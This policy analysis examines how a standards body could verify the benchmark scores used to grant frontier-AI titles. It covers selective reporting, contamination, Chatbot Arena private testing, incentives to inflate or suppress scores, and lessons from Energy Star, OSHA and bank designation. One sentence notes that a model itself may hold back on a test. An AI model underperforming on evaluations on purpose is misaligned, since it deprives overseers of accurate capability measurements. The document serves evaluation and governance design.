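| Developer declares its own score | Almost nothing for the body | Same day, even before launch | Developer picks the conditions and the results it reports |
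| Developer tests itself and an auditor checks the records | Auditor's time, plus a few repeat runs | Days to weeks | Auditor may never learn of attempts missing from the records |
| Accredited outside laboratory tests | A full test and specialist staff | Weeks, or longer with a queue | Laboratory may depend on developers for fees and access |
| Public body runs a held-out test | A full test and a steady supply of new questions | Weeks, or longer if the body is short of staff | Few qualified staff, and questions that leak with use |

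The times are rough estimates. Maintaining a held-out test costs more than running the model on it, because somebody has to keep writing questions. One attempt at the imaginary test, with 800 questions and a budget of $25 each, costs at most $20,000. According to Epoch AI, the hardest FrontierMath problems take a researcher in the field several days to solve, and writing and checking one is probably no quicker.

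Only a declaration is certain to produce a score before launch. An audit adds a check on the developer's work. If the developer wrongly scored or tampered with 40 of its 800 answers, an auditor who reads 59 logs at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But the auditor can sample only the logs that exist. If the developer ran the test ten times and kept the records of one run, every log in the sample may be genuine, and the auditor would need the developer's computing records to find the other nine runs.

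An accredited laboratory counts the attempts itself and tests under the conditions the body has set. A public body can do the same with held-out questions, but these don't stay unseen for long, because testing a closed model normally means sending them to its developer's servers. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's plan for a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. This keeps the answers out of training data, unless the company's own mathematicians or models work them out.

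### How a true score can mislead

A developer can give the body a misleading score without saying anything false. It can choose a favourable harness; the choice of harness changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results by more than 35 points. It can also run the test several times and report the best result.

Suppose a model's true score is 3 points below the cut-off and its results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. A run passes only if its result is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the true score, which happens 6.7 per cent of the time if the results follow a normal distribution. The best of ten independent runs therefore passes about half the time, since the chance that all ten fail is 0.933^10, or about 50 per cent.

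| Independent runs | Chance that the best one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |

The developer could then truthfully report that its model had scored above the cut-off. If the body used the average of all ten runs, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.6 points, and the model would have roughly one chance in a million of passing. Or the body could accept the best of ten and raise the cut-off by two points, which would cut the chance to about 6 per cent. Either correction works only if the body knows how many runs there were. Averaging removes only the luck that changes from run to run, since questions that happen to suit the model will suit it every time.

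Contamination raises scores in a different way. It occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, their answers or close copies of them. This can happen unintentionally, because the text of public benchmarks spreads across the web, and developers train on web data. The developer may not know about it, and rerunning the test under perfect conditions will reproduce the inflated score. This is the main argument for using a held-out test rather than an audit.

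Developers can also withhold poor results. If the body accepts a pass on any one of ten benchmarks, a developer can try them all and report only the pass. If the results are independent, a model with a 6.7 per cent chance of passing each benchmark is as likely to pass at least one as it would be in ten runs of a single test with the same chance of passing. A developer can also test many variants of a model and submit the one that scores best.

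A model can also score below its ability because the test was set up poorly or because the developer or the model held something back.

### OpenAI's figures for o3 and Astra

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a score of more than 25 per cent on FrontierMath, when most rivals scored around 2 per cent. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI published its own result for o3, which was closer to 10 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The two tests differed in several ways:

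| | OpenAI's announcement | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version | Public version |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | 290 |
| Harness | Possibly a more powerful internal one | Epoch AI's own |
| Computing budget | Possibly larger | Epoch AI's standard settings |
| Score | Above 25%, with a lower figure of at most 10% | About 10% |

Epoch AI suggested the differences in problems, harness and budget as possible explanations, and nobody outside OpenAI could say how much each contributed. ARC Prize, which had tested the preview of o3, said that the public o3 was a different model tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less compute than the preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the public model did significantly worse than the preview in ARC Prize's tests.

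Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December announcement included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, confirmed that the announcement had two very different scores. He did not know what the higher one meant, but suspected some combination of extra compute, tools and majority voting among answers. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get that performance from the model. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, the body would have awarded or refused the title depending on which of OpenAI's two true figures it used.

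The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that a developer's figures can change even when they are all for released models. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of OpenAI's 3 September announcement with the version online a day later.

| Result in OpenAI's post | 3 September, 2:23 pm | 3 September, about 5:20 pm | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
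| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

If the cut-off had been 80 per cent on Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 would have passed, failed and passed again in little more than a day, without anyone changing the model. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate of the performance users could get. OpenAI was considering returning Sol's ExploitBench score to 5.5 per cent because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Some of the changes helped competitors, including two Claude models that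 gained between one and two points on a healthcare test.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, because developers are often still settling the model version and test conditions just before a launch. But he wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revised a number. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They said that a company can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly, and complained that Astra's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which an outsider needs to calculate a margin of error.

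According to a note on the announcement, scores were "the maximum at any effort". Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6 per cent in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99 per cent in the published post. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter runs gave almost the same two scores at the maximum and high reasoning settings, so OpenAI may have replaced the result for one setting with the best result from any.

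The developer's ARC-AGI-3 score nearly matches the independent one, and Epoch AI's o3 result matches OpenAI's lower figure. Both matches are some evidence that self-reported scores can be accurate when both sides use the same conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 match is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because two scores so close to 100 per cent have little room to differ.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

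Developers can still report results selectively if they can take an outside test in private. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, users write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had tested many variants under hidden names and had to list only the one they chose on the public leaderboard. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard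 for models that handle images. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories.

The paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they used Cohere's models to measure how much a developer gains from private testing. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of one small model without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

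The paper also simulates the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for ten variants, and another gives about 50 points for twenty.

LMArena disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it said any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy that had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also said the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The scores of the identical copies also had overlapping margins of error. A longer technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates two effects that the simulation combined. A developer that tests many variants may find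 one that is really better, which LMArena considers a proper use of a benchmark. It may also pick one that scored well by luck, but that advantage shrinks as new votes come in.

LMArena has the better argument about how much luck can raise a score. The identical copies had margins of error of roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The luckiest of ten such copies would score about 16 points too high on average, and more votes would reduce this error. The rest of any larger gain would have to come from real differences between variants. Even the two versions of the larger model had margins of error that overlapped slightly.

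But the reply does not address the unpublished results. Willison objected that developers who can discard their poor scores have a reason to tailor models to the leaderboard, and that the public loses useful evidence about how often they fail. The defence also depends on Chatbot Arena collecting votes after a model's release, which moves a lucky score back towards the true one. Most benchmarks don't do this. If a body accepted the best of 27 private results on a fixed set of questions, there would be no later votes to correct the score.

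A developer seeking the title should be free to choose its best variant, as long as it releases that variant and the variant takes a fresh test after the choice. LMArena moved partway towards this rule. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena undertook to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena allows only generally available models on the leaderboard and logs changes to the scoring method. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently and private testing limited to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would help the designating body more than the limit would, because the body could then correct for the number of attempts.

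Private testing also gives developers material to train on. Cohere collected 5.9 per cent of the prompts when it had one variant on the leaderboard and 19.4 per cent when it had three. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles the leaderboard. Raising the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the leaderboard. The result is still good evidence that a model can improve on a test without becoming much more capable in general, even when its developer has not trained on the exact questions.

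### Energy Star and TRUSTe

Energy Star is a US government label for appliances and other products that use less energy than similar ones. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested it in 2009 and 2010, manufacturers could get the label for most products by reporting their own figures.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators invented four manufacturing companies with websites and rented mailboxes, all of which became Energy Star partners. The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. One certified product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, and nobody questioned the claim that a heat pump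 was more efficient than any model on the official list. Real companies asked two of the fake firms for products because they had seen the firms listed as partners.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification, and these four cases matter most for AI. The check worked in two of them because the programme required verification by a specific firm it had chosen. In another, the investigators got round the check by certifying that the product met a safety standard, and nobody confirmed that it did. Requiring third-party evidence therefore gave little protection when the applicant could supply the evidence itself.

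Officials answered that tests of products on sale and complaints from competitors kept manufacturers honest. GAO did not examine those controls, so its test shows how easily a fake product could get the label but not how long it would have kept it. Competitors had exposed at least one problem, with certain LG refrigerators, and their complaints led to an agreement with the Department of Energy on test methods in 2008.

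The government tightened the programme after the investigation. Since the start of 2011, products have needed certification from a body recognised by the Environmental Protection Agency, based on results from a recognised laboratory. Certification bodies must also retest a share of the products already on sale.

Frontier AI has far fewer participants than Energy Star, which had more than 2,400 manufacturers and 40,000 products. At most a few dozen developers could claim to be at the frontier, so an invented company with an invented model would attract attention at once. Rivals and researchers can test a model within hours of its release, so outside testing, a defence that GAO did not examine, is probably stronger in AI. The closest parallel to Energy Star is an unreleased model, because nobody but its developer can run it. A body that accepted a declaration for such a model would be relying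 on the developer's word as completely as Energy Star did for the heat pump.

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman used a separate set of safety ratings to compare websites with and without the seal. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, because TRUSTe did not check applicants thoroughly and the sites with the most to gain from a seal were often the least trustworthy.

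Adverse selection could affect a frontier title, since a borderline developer would gain more from the title than a company everyone already considers a leader. Applications would then come disproportionately from developers near the cut-off, for whom a lucky run matters most. Edelman's result on website certification applies only partly here, because visitors could not see how a site handled personal data, while customers can see for themselves whether a model is good at mathematics. The result also came from a certifier with weak checks, so it is an argument against lax certification rather than against certification in general.

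### Who pays the tester

An outside tester has its own interests, and the main one is usually money. Epoch AI approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before it made an agreement with OpenAI, whose models the benchmark would rank. OpenAI paid for 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it may not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. A standards body that wanted a second laboratory to repeat the test would therefore need permission from one of the developers it was judging.

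The agreement also barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch AI got that permission shortly before the o3 announcement, but did not at first explain who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open. None of this shows that Epoch AI favoured OpenAI, and it published the lower o3 score itself. But if a respected nonprofit could not easily find other funding for a difficult benchmark, an accredited laboratory may have the same trouble.

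The body can weaken the link between payment and result without new funding. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a common fund, and the body would pick the laboratory and pay it the same amount whether the model passed or failed. A developer could object to a laboratory with a financial interest in a rival but could not choose its own. This is the control that worked in GAO's test.

### Competition among certifiers

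If developers may choose their certifier, certifiers can compete by being lenient. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that risk for the benefits of competition, such as lower costs and experiments with new methods. Under the proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. Developers could opt in to one of these bodies and would face yearly audits. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

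Ball's main safeguard is collective punishment. If companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier and B's poorly supervised model causes serious harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies then lose their legal protection. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier it knows to be lax. The commission would also audit the certifiers and relicense them periodically. To limit industry influence over certifiers, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff who come from it. Ball now works for OpenAI, which could benefit from the legal protection.

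The threat of revoking a certifier's licence is strongest when each certifier has few clients. If most leading developers used the same one, revoking its licence would remove protection from nearly the whole industry, and a commission might hesitate to act. Ball calls the power a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. That leaves ordinary leniency, such as giving a borderline client one more attempt, mostly unpunished.

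Benchmark scores allow a more precise remedy than Ball's safety standards do, because two laboratories can run the same test on the same model. Each quarter, the standards body could send every accredited laboratory the same model without identifying it. A laboratory that repeatedly gave higher scores than the others would have to explain why. If the body then withdrew that laboratory's accreditation, it could have another laboratory retest every model the first had tested for its clients within, say, 60 days. Only developers whose scores were confirmed would keep their titles.

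### Public testers and thin capacity

A public tester does not need developers' fees, but it can have too much power over the result. Executive Order 14409 has the US government build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can notice if the agency makes a mistake.

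Liu would add federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors between developers and government agencies. The centres' sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They also have secure buildings and technical staff. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that another step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Department of Defense.

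This arrangement would make the assessors more independent of the developers than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which would choose the centres and already pays them. For a public title, the body could add a second check by letting university researchers rerun part of the test on retired questions.

The larger problem for any outside arrangement is a shortage of people who can do the testing. Singer and colleagues conclude that California, whose law has companies disclose evidence for the government to verify, still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. If all eleven developers that could qualify at the lowest illustrative cut-off took one outside test a quarter, the laboratories would run 44 tests a year for each benchmark, not counting retests, failed applicants and disputes.

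The body should therefore use its scarce testers where a wrong result is most likely or would matter most:

1. A developer's declaration is enough to send its model to the danger assessment, since little harm follows if the model turns out to be ordinary. It is not enough for the title.
2. A developer applying for its first title takes a test at an accredited laboratory that the body has chosen. So does any developer whose score falls in the undecided band around the cut-off.
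3. A developer that already has the title and is clearly above the line can renew it with its own test and an audit, under the same conditions as everyone else.
4. The public body keeps a held-out test for random checks and disputes. A large gap between the public and held-out scores leads to a search for contamination.

The third rule's requirement of equal test conditions is essential. OpenAI's higher score for o3 was at least 15 percentage points above what Epoch AI later measured, so o3 would have appeared to pass a 12 per cent cut-off comfortably.

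### What a designation file should hold

Whoever runs the test, the body needs a file that would let a stranger understand the result and repeat it. Epoch AI publishes much of the necessary evidence for its own tests. For most benchmarks, anyone can open a log of each run and see every exchange with the model, how each answer was scored and how many tokens the model used. For FrontierMath it shows only the logs for public questions, which is how a body could treat a held-out test. The minimum contents would be:

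1. **The model.** The exact version, a digital fingerprint of its parameters if the developer holds them, and evidence that customers or partners can use the same version at the same setting.
2. **The conditions.** Confirmation that the test met every condition in the published rule, or a list of the differences.
3. **Every attempt.** All runs of the model and its close variants on that benchmark, including abandoned ones, with their dates and scores. The developer registers each run before it starts, and an auditor compares the list with computing records.
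4. **The logs.** Each answer, its mark and the tokens used, with any case of cheating.
5. **Exposure to the test.** Which questions or answers the developer has seen, owned or paid for, and how it searched its training data for them.
6. **The other results.** Scores on every benchmark that the body lists for the title, so that the developer cannot leave out the ones it failed.
7. **The tester.** Who ran the test, who chose and paid them, and any financial interest they have in the developer or its rivals.
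8. **The independent check.** What an outsider reran or inspected, the result, and an explanation of any difference larger than the margin of error.
9. **Changes.** Every correction after filing, with the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason.

The third item is the hardest to verify, but without it the body cannot tell whether a model passed on its only attempt or on its tenth. If any item is missing, the body should mark the result as provisional and withhold the title until the developer completes the file.

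## How a prestigious status changes what developers do

A developer's temptation to leave runs out of its designation file depends on how much the title is worth to it. The title could bring a better reputation, more customers, easier recruitment, keener investors and a seat among the people who write the rules. It also obliges the developer to pay for tests, disclose information, tighten security and wait before releasing a model. If V is the value of the benefits and C is the burden of the obligations, the developer wants the title when V is greater than C.

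The same difference determines how much a developer would pay to change its result. Let Δp be the change in its chance of getting the title, and K the cost of bringing about that change, including any expected penalty. Manipulation pays when

Δp × |V − C| > K

The absolute value bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. Its sign gives the direction, because a developer will push its score up if the title is worth having and down if it is a burden. A developer far from the cut-off cannot change its chances much, so the temptation to manipulate the score is strongest near the cut-off. The formula assumes that developers weigh gains and losses accurately and act on the result. Some would never cheat and others would misjudge what a title is worth, but the formula still helps a standards body decide where to look for cheating.

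### Two invented labs

Alder and Birch are imaginary labs that each release one model a year. Alder faces a voluntary scheme that gives the title only to labs that share their models for review. Birch faces a mandatory scheme in which a frontier model must pass a 30-day review before release. All the figures are invented.

| $ million a year | Alder (voluntary) | Birch (mandatory) |
|---|---|---|
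| Customers | 30 | 30 |
| Investors | 15 | 15 |
| Recruits | 10 | 10 |
| Seat where people write the rules | 5 | 5 |
| **Value of the title** | **60** | **60** |
| Testing | 3 | 5 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 5 |
| Security | 10 | 25 |
| Delayed release | 5 | 60 |
| **Cost of the title** | **20** | **95** |
| **Value minus cost** | **+40** | **−35** |

Alder's true score is 3 points below the cut-off. As in the earlier example of repeated runs, it has a 6.7 per cent chance of passing with one run and about a 50 per cent chance with the best of ten. An honest test is therefore worth about $2.7 million to Alder on average, and reporting only the best of ten runs is worth about $20 million. The nine extra runs cost $180,000, at $20,000 each.

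Alder would still hide its extra runs even if an auditor uncovered them half the time. If it lost only the title when caught, the ten runs would still be worth $10 million, compared with $2.7 million for honesty. The body would have to add a penalty of about $29 million to remove the temptation. Having an outside laboratory run the test would be far cheaper, because Alder could then hide nothing.

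Birch's true score is just above the cut-off. It expects to earn $2 million a day from its new model, so the 30-day wait would cost it $60 million. The title is worth $25 million to Birch, so an honest test before launch would leave it $35 million worse off. Birch could instead submit the model with its reasoning time set low, score below the cut-off, and avoid both the title and the duties. The weak published score might cost it $5 million in sales, which is still $30 million better than the result of an honest test. If the rules let a model go on sale before it is tested, Birch would do better still by delaying the test, because it would avoid the wait and receive the title afterwards, for a net gain of $25 million.

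The two labs value the title equally, and only their costs differ. Birch's costs apart from the wait come to $35 million, so it would want the title if the review took 12 days and avoid it if the review took 13. When a scheme turns voluntary duties into mandatory ones, some developers near the threshold may therefore stop inflating their scores and start holding them down. The body must then change its checks, because it has to count attempts to catch inflation but rerun the test at the strongest setting customers can buy to catch suppression. The reversal is not certain, because large customers might begin to insist on the title once it carried real duties, which would raise its value.

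### The case for prestige

A voluntary body cannot compel anyone to take part, so it needs something to offer. A valuable title would draw labs into testing. A lab that had advertised the title would be embarrassed to give it up, which would discourage it from leaving the scheme. If labs also had to follow good practice to hold the title, they would have a reason to improve.

Hassabis's plan would bring few of these benefits, because the title depends on the score alone. Alder could gain the full $60 million in value while spending nothing on security or disclosure. Prestige can influence conduct only if the body can withhold the title from a high-scoring lab that behaves badly.

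### Titles that firms wanted

Other industries have tried rewarding good conduct with prestige, and one American programme came close to testing prestige alone. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began Performance Track in 2000 to recognise factories and other facilities as "top environmental performers". Members needed an environmental management system, a record of obeying the law and a public outreach programme. They also promised two to four improvements beyond legal requirements over three years. EPA offered fewer routine inspections in return, but states carry out most inspections, and only 11 of 57 states and territories gave members that benefit. The agency's seal of approval was mostly all that members received, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007).

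The seal attracted some facilities, but its prestige was not enough to keep all of them. By January 2007, 755 had applied, out of roughly 5,000 that EPA thought met at least some of the basic criteria. Of the 588 it had admitted, 110 (nearly one in five) had left voluntarily or not sought renewal, some because they saw too little value in membership.

The evaluators drew a random sample of 40 members to see what they had done. Thirty had completed a three-year cycle, and only two of those had met all their promises. This sounds worse than it was, because EPA had encouraged ambitious goals that members might miss. On average the 40 had improved by 16 per cent on their chosen measures, though five had gone backwards. The evaluators then compared the members with their industries:

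| Measure | Did better than the sector | Did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law (35 inspected facilities) | 22, on every measure | 13, on at least one measure |
| Toxic releases in 2003 (27 reporting facilities) | 22 | 5 |

Four facilities did worse on both. Most members deserved some credit, but the comparison does not show that membership improved them. An EPA-funded Harvard study by Coglianese and Nash suggests a selection effect instead. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's summary, members were facilities that valued recognition and tended to join things, and the prospect of membership had not necessarily led them to improve. The study also did not find that members performed better than comparable facilities that had not applied.

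A title can also attract firms with something to hide. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, during a decade in which the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. Members assessed themselves, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

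In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large, well-known firms. This fits the model, since a firm with a poor record gains most from a respectable label.

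Members then cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that compares each firm only with itself over time, but that method had little data to use because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others did. It is therefore safer to conclude that King and Lenox found no sign that membership sped up improvement than to conclude that membership slowed it down. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even if the programme had no effect.

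Defenders of Responsible Care replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the industry had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes discipline members through pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

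The Voluntary Protection Programs show what can happen when a firm must report a good number to keep its title. Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has used these programmes to recognise exemplary workplaces, which it exempts from routine inspections. A site must normally keep its injury and illness rates below its industry's average. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (GAO, 2009) reviewed the files of a representative sample of 184 sites. Among sites with comparable figures, 35 per cent had reported rates that differed from those OSHA noted on its visits. One had reported zero when the true rate was 1.7. GAO did not establish how many of the errors were deliberate or made the site look safer. But some employees told GAO that managers used the rate requirement to pressure workers not to report injuries. If so, those managers were using Alder's strategy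 in another industry.

OSHA was slow to take the title away from sites that had fatal accidents. Of the 30 sites that had them between January 2003 and August 2008, 17 stayed in the programmes until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another kept the highest grade, "Star", after OSHA cited it for seven serious violations related to a death. Meanwhile, OSHA was setting its regional offices targets for new members, and the number of sites more than doubled in five years, from 1,039 to 2,174. Measuring success by the number of titles awarded gives an agency a reason not to look closely at the sites that hold them.

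These findings concern administration. GAO could not determine whether membership had made workplaces safer, because OSHA had never compared members with similar non-members. *VPPPA Supports GAO Recommendations for VPP* (EHS Today) quotes the members' association, which pointed to a 2004 GAO report in which employers and employees at nine sites described fewer injuries. Testimony from nine sites is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to call the programmes useless. OSHA accepted the need for better controls, and *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009) sets out the changes its acting head ordered that August.

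The three programmes are evidence that firms will seek recognition. They are much weaker evidence that recognition changes what firms do, and all three relied heavily on members' own reports.

### Designations that firms avoided

Banks have had the opposite experience of designation. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, scores large banks each year on how much damage their failure could do to the world's financial system. A bank's score is a weighted average of its share of 12 kinds of activity. A bank that scores 130 basis points (1.3 per cent) or more becomes a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital worth at least 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises in steps with the score. Ten of the 12 measures describe the bank's position at the end of its financial year.

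A bank just above a threshold can therefore shrink its balance sheet in December and expand it again in January, a practice called window dressing. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) estimated quarterly scores for 166 banks in the European Union between late 2014 and early 2020. The designated banks' scores fell by nearly 20 basis points on average at year-end, and some fell by more than 70. Without these falls, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year, including three that avoided designation. The 13 banks saved more than €31 billion in required capital.

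A year-end dip might have innocent causes, such as taxes or customers who want cash. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, separated these causes from the effect of the designation rules. They used data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks, which accounted for 97 per cent of the world's privately traded derivatives by face value, and compared banks close to a threshold with banks further away. The two groups behaved much alike before the rules took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives at year-end by significantly more, as the model would predict.

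*Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (Naylor and colleagues, 2024) attributed about half of the year-end fall in derivatives to the rules. That half was around €30 trillion in face value, or 5 per cent of global activity, though the paper gave a range of 3 to 5 per cent. Derivatives make up less than 7 per cent of a bank's score, so even a measure with a small weight can distort behaviour. The results for repos, a form of short-term lending, were less robust. The Financial Services Forum's *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing* found no clear and compelling case, in data from 2018 to 2023, that American banks systematically reduce such activity at year-end. The forum represents the designated American banks, which would prefer lower capital requirements, and its objection does not address the evidence from banks elsewhere.

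The Basel Committee proposed in 2024 that banks report averages over the year instead of a year-end figure, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. There is some reason to expect this to work, since Garcia and colleagues cite earlier American research in which greater use of quarterly averages undid much of the window dressing of capital ratios. Averages would not help with a benchmark, because a developer could submit a weakened model every time. The nearest equivalent for benchmarks is an unannounced test of the version that customers are using.

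Relative scores also allow one firm's manipulation to affect others. The ECB (2023) notes that one bank's window dressing leaves some other banks better off and others worse off, because each bank's score is a share of the total. An AI cut-off tied to the leader's score would have a similar effect. If the leader held its score down by five points, the cut-off would also fall by five, and rivals could become subject to mandatory duties. A leader that expected to have those duties anyway might prefer that its rivals had them too.

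Firms can also fight a designation openly or change their business to escape it. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important in 2014. MetLife sued, and in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) Judge Rosemary Collyer struck the designation down, partly because the council had refused to consider what it would cost the company. The council had also designated GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, in 2013. General Electric announced in 2015 that it would sell most of the business, and the council lifted the designation in 2016 after GE Capital's assets had fallen by more than half. General Electric also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing, so the designation was not its only motive.

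GE Capital's response was arguably a success for the regulator, because the company really had become less important to the financial system. An AI developer might likewise respond to mandatory duties by building a less dangerous model. Making its model appear weaker would be easier, but it would hurt the developer more than window dressing hurts a bank, because a low published score makes the developer look worse than its rivals to everyone choosing a model. A bank's customers hardly notice if it shrinks briefly in December.

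### Objections to rewarding capability

A title for high scores could speed up the race that the standards body is supposed to govern. Alder could close its three-point gap honestly by training a bigger model sooner, and the title would justify spending up to $40 million a year on that. Supporters can reasonably argue that the title would add little to the incentives of labs well above the cut-off, since they already compete for customers and investors. The argument is less convincing for labs just below the cut-off, and it fails if the cut-off rises with the best score. If the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, every holder must improve at the same pace to avoid falling further behind the leader.

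Making the title pass-or-fail would partly remedy this, because nobody would earn extra prestige by scoring far above the cut-off. The gap between the entry and exit lines also lets holders ease off for a while without losing the title. If the body coordinates a slowdown, it should freeze both the cut-off and existing titles for that period. Otherwise a lab that slowed down as asked could lose its status to one that refused.

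Buyers may also mistake the title for a safety mark. EPA called Performance Track members top performers without comparing them with their peers, and a job applicant who saw OSHA's Star at the site with seven serious violations would have wrongly concluded that it was safe. Stating on every certificate that the title measures capability, and publishing the danger assessment beside it, would help careful buyers. But labs profit when customers read more into the title than it means, so their advertising will tend to leave the explanation out. The body should therefore make the accurate wording a condition of using the title.

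The objection about a two-tier market is partly that any cut-off separates labs with nearly equal scores. Meta fell only 0.3 points short on version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, but a gap that small could become a real difference in resources if customers and recruits favoured the labs with the title. The duties would also burden small labs more. Alder's $20 million is 2 per cent of annual revenue for a lab that earns $1 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

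Public rankings already separate labs, and a title that anyone can win at the next test is less rigid than a licence. The body can further reduce the divide between labs with and without the title by publishing each score with its margin of error and by paying for small labs' tests from the common fund. It can't remove the divide entirely, because no lab would seek a title that conferred no advantage. The divide is more likely to last if large firms control the criteria.

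### Making the title depend on conduct

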